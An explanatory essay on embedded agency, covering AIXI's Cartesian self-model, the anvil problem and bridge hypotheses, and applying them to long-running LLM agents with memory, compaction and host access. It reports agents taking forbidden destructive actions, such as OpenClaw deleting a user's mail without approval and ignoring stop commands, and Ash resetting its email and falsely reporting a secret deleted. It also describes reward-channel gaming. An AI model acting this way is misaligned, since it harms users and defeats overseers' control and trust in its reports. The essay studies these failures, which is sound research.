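# Whether embeddedness problems grow with agent persistence, continual learning and infrastructure access

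## What is naturalized induction, and what goes wrong without it?

Naturalized induction is learning about a world that contains the learner. The idea belongs to the study of embedded agency, the part of AI theory that deals with agents as physical parts of the environments they model and act on. All real agents are embedded in this way. For example, a robot's memories are stored on chips that can be altered by heat, moisture, other programs and the robot itself. The standard mathematical models of ideal learning instead describe a *Cartesian agent*, which models its own reasoning as outside the world and connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

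Theorists, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have worked on this gap since the early 2010s. For years it had little bearing on software in use. Developers now build AI agents that run for long periods, keep their own notes, continue learning after release and operate the computers that run them. Each of these features gives the world another way to change the agent. Whether the gap becomes a practical fault in such systems is disputed.

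### The player outside the game

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce the Cartesian picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head in full detail, and he is uncertain only about which one he is playing. Nothing in the game can reach his brain, so he never has to think about himself and can plan as though he were indivisible and unchanging.

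Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Demski and Garrabrant list four things that set her apart: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Because Emmy is smaller than the world, she cannot store even one complete and correct hypothesis about it. Ordinary Bayesian learning begins with a list of complete hypotheses and strikes out the ones that fail, so Emmy has nothing to start from. Because she is made of ordinary parts, other objects can break or rearrange those she thinks with.

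Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting problems under four headings. Decision theory covers how an agent should choose when its choice is itself a fact about the world. The embedded world-models heading covers how an agent can learn about a world larger than itself. Robust delegation covers how an agent can build or become a more capable successor without losing its original goals, and subsystem alignment covers how to keep an agent's internal parts from working against the whole. Naturalized induction falls mainly under embedded world-models, though Demski and Garrabrant regard all four as aspects of one problem.

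### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The exact version of Alexei starts with a prediction problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. An agent receives one bit at a time from an environment and must give a probability for the next bit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print bits. Before any data arrive, a program *n* bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so a 10-bit program starts at about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program at about one in a million. Each time a bit arrives, the agent discards every program that printed something else and predicts with the ones that remain. This procedure, called Solomonoff induction, formalizes Occam's razor. Solomonoff later proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the bits, as Soares recounts in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015). No real computer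 can carry out the procedure, since it requires running every possible program.

Marcus Hutter extended the scheme in 2000 to an agent that acts. His AIXI sends out an action *a* at each step and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability that an environment $\nu$ produces certain percepts up to time *t* when the agent takes certain actions up to time *t*. AIXI mixes all such hypotheses and picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the mixture:

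$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad \pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment $\nu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ would collect on average if the mixture $\xi$ generated the percepts. The sum runs over the "lower semicomputable" environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. These include every world that a computer could simulate.

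AIXI itself is missing from that sum for two reasons. The first is that every hypothesis takes AIXI's actions as given and has to account only for its percepts. The double bar marks this division, with percepts on the left and actions on the right. No term in the sum describes where the actions come from, so none describes a spilled drink or a software update that alters how AIXI picks them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. Its actions respond to percepts, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its fixed policy.

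The other reason is that AIXI is harder to compute than anything it considers. To choose an action, it must weigh every program, including those that never finish, and no program can do that exactly. So none of the programs it weighs describes a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to two such agents that meet. Each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment is outside the class that either one considers. The proofs that AIXI learns well assume that the true environment is in that class, so they no longer apply.

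Shrinking the agent until a computer can run it does not solve the problem, as Soares explains. Suppose an inductor considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per turn. To consider them all, the inductor itself must run for more than *t* steps per turn. Any universe that contains the inductor must then also run for more than *t* steps per turn, so the inductor has excluded every such universe and assigns probability zero to its own existence. Later variants of AIXI do put agent and environment on the same level of computability, but they assume unlimited computing power.

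### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the best-known illustration of this omission. In a passage quoted in the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, he predicts that AIXI and its computable approximation AIXItl will eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

Suppose a machine running AIXI controls a robot arm in a laboratory, with an anvil within reach. The agent compares carrying on with its work to dropping the anvil on the casing that holds its processor. For each action, it runs every hypothesis consistent with its past percepts forward to its horizon, the last time step whose rewards it counts. AIXI's formula alternates between averaging over percepts and maximising over actions, so the calculation for the step just after the impact still has the agent choosing the best action, with undamaged reasoning and a complete memory of the past.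 The formula can represent the blow changing what the agent sees next, but it has no term for the blow changing how the agent chooses.

AIXI predicts what it will see using programs that fit its history, and it gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose two programs have correctly predicted every percept so far. One continues to generate laboratory scenes after the anvil lands, perhaps with a dented casing in view. The other is ten bits longer because it has an extra instruction to stop all output when the anvil lands, so it starts with 1/1,024 of the shorter program's weight. Since the evidence fits both equally well, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 in favor of the shorter program when the arm releases the anvil.

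Bensinger (2014) makes this point more generally in *The Problem with AIXI*. A program that can print 0, print 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only print 0 or 1, and an agent that has never halted has no evidence to justify the extra length. In the essay, which is written as a dialogue, AIXI's defender replies that Solomonoff inductors can predict endings. After seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, they would expect 2 and then zeros. Bensinger answers that an agent's percepts don't count down like this as it walks towards a cliff.

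Because the agent's calculation assumes it will survive, the agent treats dropping the anvil on itself as an ordinary experiment. If a hypothesis with reasonable weight predicts a large reward after the crash, the agent expects to gain by testing it. If the test fails, the agent can't learn from the failure as a scientist would, because the crash destroys the machine that does the learning.

The claim that AIXI cannot represent an ending is too strong if taken literally. Wyeth points out in a comment on Bensinger's essay that AIXI's hypotheses include programs that loop forever without printing anything more. If an environment gives probability 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other possible percept, the missing 0.1 is the probability that the interaction stops. Histories that have stopped add nothing to the expected reward, so if rewards are never negative, an AIXI that expected the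 anvil to end its history would leave the anvil alone. Wyeth thinks termination could be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases. He also reports that Hutter doubts the problem will matter in practice, because an agent with a camera can learn about its hardware by watching itself act.

This weakens the anvil problem without removing it. AIXI might come to expect an ending because of some regularity in its percepts, but it cannot reach that expectation as an engineer would, by noticing that the processor under the anvil computes its choices.

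### Three symptoms

Bensinger counts the anvil as a case of *immortalism*, one of three symptoms he traces to the Cartesian boundary. The agent expects to keep receiving percepts whatever happens to its body, and its past experience shapes what it expects them to be. If grit on the lens has often blurred its view, he suggests, AIXI might predict that smashing the camera will let it see more clearly. Watching another machine be destroyed would not by itself correct the error. A person who sees a stranger collapse after a drink concludes that the same drink would harm her too, because she believes they are the same sort of creature. AIXI cannot classify itself with the machines it observes, because none of its hypotheses describes a machine that is AIXI.

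*Preference solipsism* is Bensinger's term for an agent that values only its own percepts. AIXI's reward is part of its percept, so AIXI values anything that produces the right reading as much as the thing its designers wanted. Soares imagines an agent whose reward depends on smiling faces in a video stream. A capable one would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there. He also cites a genetic search for an oscillating circuit, which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. The search produced a design that met the criterion through a channel the experimenters had not meant to provide, using the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

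Preference solipsism depends less on the Cartesian boundary than the other two symptoms do. Readers of Bensinger's essay pointed to a variant of AIXI whose goals concern the state of the environment. Such an agent would have no motive to fool its own camera, but it would still have no model of its own hardware.

AIXI also fails to represent self-improvement. An engineer who adds memory to a machine expects it to solve harder problems afterwards. AIXI treats the new memory as one more object in the environment, and its calculation already assumes that its future choices will be the best possible ones. Programmers could reward it for installing the memory, but Bensinger replies that the agent would then be predicting what makes people press the reward button, without understanding that the change affects how it will reason. AIXI itself needs no upgrades, because it has unlimited computing power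 by definition, but the failure matters for limited machines that someone might model on it.

### Bridge hypotheses

In all these cases, AIXI lacks any belief that ties a physical state to its own thinking. Such a belief, called a *bridge hypothesis*, identifies which physical states correspond to the agent's perceptions and computations, and the agent can revise it in light of evidence.

A machine's thermometer reads 71 degrees, and the machine stores the number in eight memory cells as 01000111. A Cartesian agent has 71 in its history and looks for hypotheses about the room that would produce it. It can even learn that the thermometer is unreliable, because it can treat a faulty thermometer as part of the environment that produces its percepts. If a stray charge flips one of the cells an hour later, the pattern becomes 01100111, which is 103. The agent's record of the past is now wrong,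 and AIXI has no hypothesis for this. Its formula takes the history as given and bases every future action in its plan on an intact copy of that history.

An agent with bridge hypotheses holds two linked beliefs. The first is that these eight cells hold a certain pattern of charge. The second, the bridge, is that this pattern is the agent's record of the earlier reading. With both beliefs, the agent can consider whether a hot room or a damaged cell better explains the reading. It can predict that a power cut will erase the record, so it can make a copy first. If technicians move its records to another disk, it can revise the bridge and keep the rest of its physical model.

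Giving AIXI more information about its hardware would not solve this problem. The defender in Bensinger's dialogue proposes a scanner that reads the agent's own transistors and feeds the results back as percepts. AIXI would become very good at predicting the scanner's output, but it would still calculate its future actions as if nothing could corrupt its memories, because the scanner adds data without changing the form of its hypotheses.

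So far, bridge hypotheses describe what a solution should do more than how to build one. They need a precise form and sensible prior weights, and AIXI's formula provides neither. One reader of Bensinger's essay objected that they only postpone the problem, because something must still identify one end of the bridge as the agent itself in a way that changes what the agent does.

### Soares's two problems

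Soares asks what problem, exactly, a learner inside its world has to solve, and he works by comparison with Solomonoff's. Solomonoff's problem has a set of environments, a way to score predictions and a weighting. If $M_t$ is the bit that environment *M* prints at turn *t*, and $A_t$ is the probability that agent *A* gave to a 1, then

$$S_M(A)=\sum_t \big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big],\qquad \mathrm{SI}(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

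where $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits it takes to specify *M*. With natural logarithms, an agent that gave 0.9 to a bit that turned out to be 1 loses about 0.11 on that turn, and one that gave it 0.1 loses about 2.3. The task is to find the agent with the highest SI.

Soares could not specify any of the three ingredients for the naturalized problem. Almost none of the programs in Solomonoff's set contain the agent, so the set should be restricted to those that do, but it has proved hard to define when a program contains an algorithm. The set must also include the actual universe, whose physics may differ from what we expect. Scoring is difficult because a learner inside the world might build itself a new sensor, or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should improve its score. The environment may also act on the learner's internals,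 which $S_M$ does not allow for. Program length is a natural measure of a program's simplicity, but "possible realities" may have no such measure. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have since proposed a candidate theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explains in an interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

Soares's other problem is interaction, where an agent must achieve goals from inside the world as well as predict it. He illustrates it with the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box and takes all ten, but working out how to do X means reversing a hash, which takes a lot of computation and so generates heat. A thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward is 1 for P, 10 for X and 0 for overheating. A real computer could play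 this game, but Hutter's framework can't represent it. In that framework, an environment is a program that receives actions and returns percepts. If two agents both output X, but only one overheats while working it out, that agent should receive 0 and the other 10. A program whose only input is the action must give both the same reward.

Simply adding the agent to its own world-model creates a new problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to know that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then zero, so the usual rule for conditional probability gives an expected value of 0/0 for taking the five.

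Agents that reason by proof can do worse. One such agent looks for a proof of a statement such as "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If it finds such a proof, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. If the statement were provable, the agent would take the five and get 5. The part about the ten would also hold, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true. So the agent can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem (1955), any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. The Cartesian boundary made the consequences of each possible action well defined, and a theory that gives it up needs another way to define them.

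### Gaps in theory and faults in systems

AIXI is a definition that no computer can run. The objection is that it would reason badly about itself even with unlimited computing power and data, so it is the wrong ideal for practical learners to approximate. Soares defends the research by arguing that without a formal statement of the problem a smarter-than-human system faces, designers could not justify high confidence that the system will handle it, and that testing alone would not be enough. His argument could be sound even if every existing system copes well.

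A trained language model does not start from Solomonoff's prior or calculate AIXI's maximum. Its training text includes many accounts of computers that overheat, fail and lose files, and the definition of AIXI does not determine what a network learns from them about its own hardware. A *self-model error* is a wrong prediction that an agent makes because it leaves its own memory, learning or hardware out of its model of the world. Showing that a trained system makes such errors requires evidence about that system, such as evidence that its training instilled the Cartesian assumption or that its designers built the assumption into the software around it.

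A single accident is only weak evidence that an agent lacks naturalized induction. In the discussion under Bensinger's essay, one parent remarked that small children would get hurt by exactly this kind of mistake if nobody watched them, and Bensinger agreed that a naturalized design is not enough without plenty of representative experience. Elsewhere in the discussion, he distinguishes errors caused by a biased prior from errors caused by too little data. An agent may drop an anvil on itself because it has never seen anything get hurt, or because its hypotheses don't allow for its own destruction. An observer can tell these cases apart only after the agent gets more experience, which would correct the inexperienced agent's mistake but not the Cartesian agent's.

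## Why would an episodic chat model be spared, and what is forecast for its successors?

Language models answered questions for years without any accident resembling the anvil. They may have learned a better picture of themselves than AIXI could form, or they may share AIXI's flaw but run in a product that gives it almost no way to do harm. If the second explanation, the *dormancy argument*, is right, a clean record in chat is weak evidence that the same model would avoid such accidents while running on a server for a month.

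### Where an agent keeps its state

An agent built on a language model has three kinds of state. The weights are the numbers set during training. The memory is the text the agent can draw on, from the current conversation to any files it has saved. The running process is the program being executed, along with its machine, permissions and open connections.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides a working agent into the model, the harness around it, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the work. The model itself is only the weights. The harness, or runtime, builds the prompts, stores the memory, executes the actions and enforces the permissions. The same weights can run behind a chat window or operate a server, so what an agent can damage depends heavily on its harness and its environment.

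On its own, a language model is a function, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability of a continuation *y* given a prompt *x* and weights $\theta$. It keeps no memory of earlier calls. A chatbot seems to remember because its runtime feeds the earlier conversation back into each new prompt, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) adds that this apparent continuity depends on how the earlier text is selected and summarized. If the history is incomplete or altered, the system can lose or reverse its earlier decisions.

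### Four conditions

An *episodic model* has frozen weights, and its operator discards its working state at the end of each conversation or task. The Cartesian picture fits a chat system of this kind almost exactly. The conversation so far plays the part of the percepts, the reply is the action, and four conditions keep everything else out:

- The weights are frozen. Nothing a user types changes how the model computes its replies, just as nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy.
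- The memory is wiped. If something corrupts the transcript, the damage ends with the conversation.
- Actions are limited to text. The model can describe a command that erases a disk, but it cannot run one.
- The host is out of reach. No reply can alter the machine that computes it, beyond taking up some of its time.

Suppose an episodic chat model wrongly predicts that it would keep reasoning even if its data center caught fire. The error is harmless because no reply the model could give would start the fire or put it out. An error in an agent's self-model does harm only when one of the agent's choices depends on it, and under these conditions hardly any of the model's choices depend on such errors.

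A chat model is not perfectly separated from its environment. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit, an AI researcher, points out that a deployed model's outputs work as actions, because people post them online or act on them. Developers may also train later models on conversations with earlier ones, so a model's text can reach its successors months later. Within a single conversation, the boundary between the model and its environment still holds.

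Each new capability removes one of the conditions and opens a route from the agent's actions back to its own state.

| Capability | Condition it removes | Route back to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes and files | Memory wiped | Text the agent writes today enters its prompt next week |
| Training after deployment | Weights frozen | Today's actions become training data for tomorrow's agent |
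| Tools | Actions limited to text | Commands change files, accounts and services the agent later relies on |
| Access to the host | Host out of reach | The agent can edit its own instructions, fill its disk or stop its process |

These capabilities can arrive separately, so Zhu and Cai object to ranking AI systems on a single scale of autonomy. A model may reason well with no authority to act, and a weak model may hold broad credentials. They also distinguish several kinds of persistence, including a stored memory, a task record that lets work resume, and a lasting permission. Losing a memory means losing some information, but an agent that keeps a permission can still use it by mistake months after the job that required it.

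Eko, the agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), shows how little it takes to remove the memory condition. It is an unmodified coding assistant, such as Claude Code or Codex, that controls a body in a simulated world. An added program prompts it to continue whenever it stops. Eko's context resets every hour, but two files remain, one recording past events and the other holding knowledge, beliefs and reusable techniques. If Eko writes something false in the second file, later sessions may start from that falsehood even though the underlying model has not changed.

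*Agents in the Large* (2026) cautions that stored memory does not by itself widen what an agent manages. An agent may keep notes for years and still organize all its work around one bounded task at a time. Such an agent can still make self-model errors, because a wrong note about itself from one task can mislead it in the next.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that lacked more of the conditions that would spare an episodic chat model. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with persistent storage, an email account and unrestricted command-line access. It could edit any file in its workspace, including its operating instructions, which the runtime inserted into the prompt on every turn. An agent could therefore change its later behavior by editing a text file, without any change to its weights.

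### The designated computing environment

The dormancy argument holds that ignoring the hardware is harmless in a chat system. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, has argued that a system in such a position would also not need to model its effects on the hardware. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) develops the argument in defense of imitation learners, which are trained to predict what a human would do. The paper responds to Yudkowsky's worry that a very good predictor might contain a goal-directed part that decides which thoughts are worth computing, and that this part might try to take control of the world to predict better.

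Cohen and Hutter reply that this part, the subagent, needs beliefs about what its actions do, and compare two models it could hold. In Model N, its actions affect only the computation that produces the prediction. In Model M, they also affect the Earth, because a computer on Earth carries out that computation. So far, every visible effect has occurred inside the computation. Engineers build computers so that their physical states follow the program, and an accidental leak to the outside is very unlikely. Model N therefore explains the whole record and is simpler than Model M, so Occam's razor favors it. A subagent that believes Model N has no reason to look for a leak, which makes a first leak unlikely.

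Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs an extra rule to connect actions to the computer, even though the subagent must already know a great deal about the Earth, which includes the computer, to predict humans. A description of the Earth covers only what the subagent actually does, and choosing an action also requires predictions about the alternatives. To evaluate those, the model needs a rule that sets the state of one particular computer to match whichever action is under consideration, which makes the model longer. This argument rests on their more general claim that any world-model used for choosing needs inputs and outputs.

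In the anvil problem, the same preference for shorter hypotheses leads AIXI to leave out the link to its hardware. Bensinger treats this omission as a defect, while Cohen and Hutter treat it as a protection. Both can be right, because the omission becomes dangerous only once the agent can affect its hardware.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a part of a pure imitator, so applying the argument to chat systems takes a further step. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners that training keeps close to a purely predictive base policy. The premise about history carries over in a narrower form. A chat model's replies plainly affect the user, but none of them has visibly affected the machine that produces them.

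That premise no longer holds when an agent has wider access. If a coding agent deletes a file, lists the folder and finds the file gone, its history no longer fits a model in which its actions affect only its own computation. Cohen and Hutter argue from a contained history to a contained model, so their argument leaves open what an agent with a wider history will believe, including whether it will make mistakes about itself. Wider access also gives the agent evidence, since it can watch its commands take effect and learn that its actions affect the machine.

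The most awkward case lies in between, with an agent that has edited 5,000 project files, none of which held its own memory or instructions. It could conclude that edits change the project, or that they also change the agent when the file belongs to it. Both beliefs fit all 5,000 edits, and the first is shorter, but only the second predicts what happens if the next edit touches the agent's memory file. If the agent is a language model, its training text about configuration files may be enough to favor the second belief before any accident happens.

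### A weak and a strong forecast

The weak forecast is that persistence, continual learning and infrastructure access will give agents more occasions for self-model errors, and the strong forecast is that these errors will outpace learning and repair. The weak forecast can be true even if the harm shrinks, just as traffic deaths can fall while people drive more miles each year. Supporting the strong forecast would require evidence of how often the errors occur and how quickly agents and engineers correct them.

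MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the closing essay of Demski and Garrabrant's series, comes close to a general version of the forecast. It describes the dualist picture as an approximation "especially prone to breaking down as AI systems get smarter", but it ties the breakdown to intelligence and doesn't mention persistence or access. It also mostly declines to connect its research problems to particular failures in AI systems. Its worry is that developers will build powerful systems using the wrong basic concepts, and it doesn't predict a certain kind of accident.

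Shapira and colleagues come closer to both forms of the forecast. In their study, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them, and the paper reports eleven main cases of failure. Shapira and colleagues argue that greater autonomy and access can turn small conceptual mistakes into irreversible actions on a system, which is the weak forecast extended to mistakes of every kind. They also write that the agents lacked a self-model, and that the software around the model may be unable to close the gap between what agents attempt and what they understand. They warn that the safety gap may widen if developers add capability without addressing the deeper limitations, which is close to the strong forecast.

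However, the researchers' term "self-model" is broader than the category of self-model errors. It includes knowing when a task exceeds one's competence and knowing who can read one's messages. An agent could understand its hardware perfectly and still overrate its skill. The study was designed to find vulnerabilities, so it gives no failure rates, and the researchers do not claim that the failures cannot be fixed. People initiated most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to start, so the study is weak evidence about how errors build up in an agent that people leave alone.

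Zhu and Cai reviewed research published up to the end of August 2026. They found that the evidence that agents can act in more ways is better than the evidence that agents recover from failures or that anyone can verify their work. They present this as an imbalance in the evidence and say it is not a measured law of growth.

None of these papers makes the strong forecast in full. It combines a mechanism from the critics of AIXI, a condition for dormancy that Cohen and Hutter use to argue for safety, and a warning about repair from Shapira and colleagues, who studied a broader class of failures. Someone could accept all three and still expect learning to keep pace.

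### How exposure adds up

An invented example shows why the number of actions matters. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 damages the agent's own state, for example by replacing a true entry in its memory file with a false one. If *p* is the chance of damage per action, the chance of at least one such event in *n* actions is

$$P(n)=1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.0001, the chance is about 0.2% over 20 actions and about 63% over 10,000.

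An operator who runs 500 separate sessions of 20 actions also reaches 10,000 actions, with the same 63% chance of damage somewhere among them. In this example, persistence does not change how often accidents happen, but it makes their effects last much longer. If every session ends with a reset, on average only about 10 of the 10,000 actions take place between damage and the next reset. In one continuous run with no repair, an average of about 3,700 take place after damage.

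The example assumes a constant rate of damage and an agent that never learns. Research on a related rate, how often agents fail at tasks, gives reason to doubt that such rates stay constant. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time might explain why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it would succeed a quarter of the time on tasks twice that long. Ord called the evidence suggestive and has since changed his mind.

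Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, $S(t)=\exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$, where $S(t)$ is the chance of getting through a task of length *t* without failing and *s* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls over time if $\kappa$ is smaller. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Hamilton, in one of these analyses, estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord now concludes that failure rates decline as a task goes on.

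The result of this example depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the chance of damage over the first 20 actions stays at 0.2%, the chance over 10,000 actions falls from 63% to about 42% when $\kappa$ is 0.9, and to about 8% when $\kappa$ is 0.6. These values of $\kappa$ describe task failure, and damage to an agent's own state may follow a different pattern.

A falling rate does not prove learning either, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains. Suppose half the tasks carry a high constant risk and half a low one. Agents fail most of the high-risk tasks early, so the tasks still running later are mainly low-risk. The average rate falls even though the risk within each task is constant. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations.

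The rate might also rise. A false note can cause further errors, and an operator may grant wider permissions after several quiet weeks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported in February 2026 that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working autonomously for longer. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* gives the figures as over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Longer runs raise *n* in the formula, but *p* is still unknown.

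### Sorting the accidents

An agent can damage itself without making a self-model error. Sometimes the mistake is its designers' *boundary assumption* that the agent and the world affect each other only through designated channels. Suppose designers keep an agent's activity log in a folder they believe it cannot write to. The agent discovers that it can, correctly predicts what an edit would do, and makes the edit. The boundary assumption has failed, but the agent's model of itself was accurate. An agent can also be wrong about itself while the boundary assumption holds. For example, it might promise a user that it will remember her preferences next week, only for the runtime to wipe its memory as the designers intended.

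An investigator can sort a case by asking whether the agent lacked a fact, left itself out of its model, or foresaw the effect and acted anyway. It helps to have the agent predict what would happen if it took the action, and what would happen if a different agent took the same action on an identical machine. If it is wrong about both machines, it lacked a fact. If it is right about the other machine but wrong about its own, it left itself out of its model. If it is right about both and still acts, the remedy is to change its goals, instructions or permissions. Repeated trials of the agent's behavior would be better evidence than an interview, because its answers may differ from the predictions that guided its action.

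Explaining an accident involving Ash, an agent in Shapira and colleagues' study, takes more than one of these answers. A researcher who was not Ash's owner sent it a fictional password, asked it to keep the secret and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under continued pressure, it offered to reset its local email account, called this the "nuclear" option, asked for confirmation and went ahead. Ash lost access to its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

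Ash did not take into account that a local reset leaves the remote mailbox untouched, which would explain its false report. An agent that missed this fact would make the same mistake about any other machine. Ash seems more likely to have foreseen the loss of email access, given the name it chose and its request for confirmation, although the record does not establish exactly what it expected to lose. Shapira and colleagues compare the accident to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. They think Ash failed to realize that its owner would lose the email service too. None of these explanations requires Ash to have left itself out of its model.

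Another of their cases is a better candidate for a self-model error. An agent read its own earlier messages in a shared chat channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. It had failed to connect a record in the world with its own past activity, a connection that a bridge hypothesis supplies. But the agent may only have lacked a fact, such as which account name was its own. If clearly labeling its messages ended the confusion, a missing fact would be the better explanation. If the agent kept track of every other participant's messages and still misread its own, the case for a self-model error would be much stronger.

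## What changes when an agent runs for weeks and manages its own memory?

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent that works for weeks soon produces more text than fits in this window. It then works from only part of that text, and often chooses which part to keep.

### The memory loop

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, describe one step of such an agent with two formulas:

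$$m_t=\mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M},o_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\mathcal{I},o_t,m_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is a new observation, such as an email. The runtime searches the memory store $\mathcal{M}$ for relevant entries and puts the result, $m_t$, into the prompt beside the standing instructions $\mathcal{I}$. The model, with weights $\theta$, then picks the action $a_t$.

Over a longer stretch, the agent also changes the store it reads from. An agent that runs a shop might go through the loop like this:

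1. Observe: a supplier's email moves a delivery to Friday.
2. Act: the agent replies to confirm.
3. Write: it saves a note with the new date.
4. Compact: the prompt nears the size limit, so the model summarizes its work and the runtime puts the summary in place of the history.
5. Retrieve: on Thursday a customer asks about stock, and the runtime finds the note.
6. Act again: the agent answers from the note, with the email no longer in view.

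In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the trigger for the fourth step as $\ell(H)\geq\alpha L_{\max}$, where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history, $L_{\max}$ is the context limit and $\alpha$ is a fraction the designers choose. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and $\alpha$ at 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens.

The note in the third step matters only because it affects what the agent does on Thursday. It has no effect on the supplier or the customer on the day the agent writes it. When an agent writes a note or a summary, it is therefore acting on its own future behavior.

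Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, define an always-on agent by the lasting state that shapes its actions, whether or not it runs continuously. They point out that this state can come to authorize behavior as well as inform it. For example, a stored preference may silently settle the details of an action, and a summary from months ago may override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

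Bensinger criticized AIXI for assuming that its future actions will follow from intact memories. AIXI plans as if its action at a later step *k* will be $\pi(h_{<k})$, a function of the complete history up to then. After compaction, an agent's action is instead $\pi(C(h_{<k}))$, where *C* summarizes the history. An agent that planned like AIXI would see no reason to write down an instruction, because it would assume that it will still have the complete history at every later step.

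Language-model agents write notes, often because their prompts tell them to, so the habit alone does not show that they understand what notes are for. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running a simulated business, wrote a long summary every day but never looked any of them up. The paper adds that the writing may still have helped the model to reason.

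### An instruction lost in compaction

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described an accident with OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction at that point. It started deleting mail in bulk, and she ran to the machine to stop it.

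Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue diagnosed the cause herself and was not certain of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on while she told it to stop three times in three minutes, as her screenshot shows. A summary written before those messages could not have dropped them.

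Wang and colleagues recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They told an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest deletions but wait for approval before acting. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue" that did not approve any deletions. They ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five wordings of the message. The agent deleted no mail before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions.

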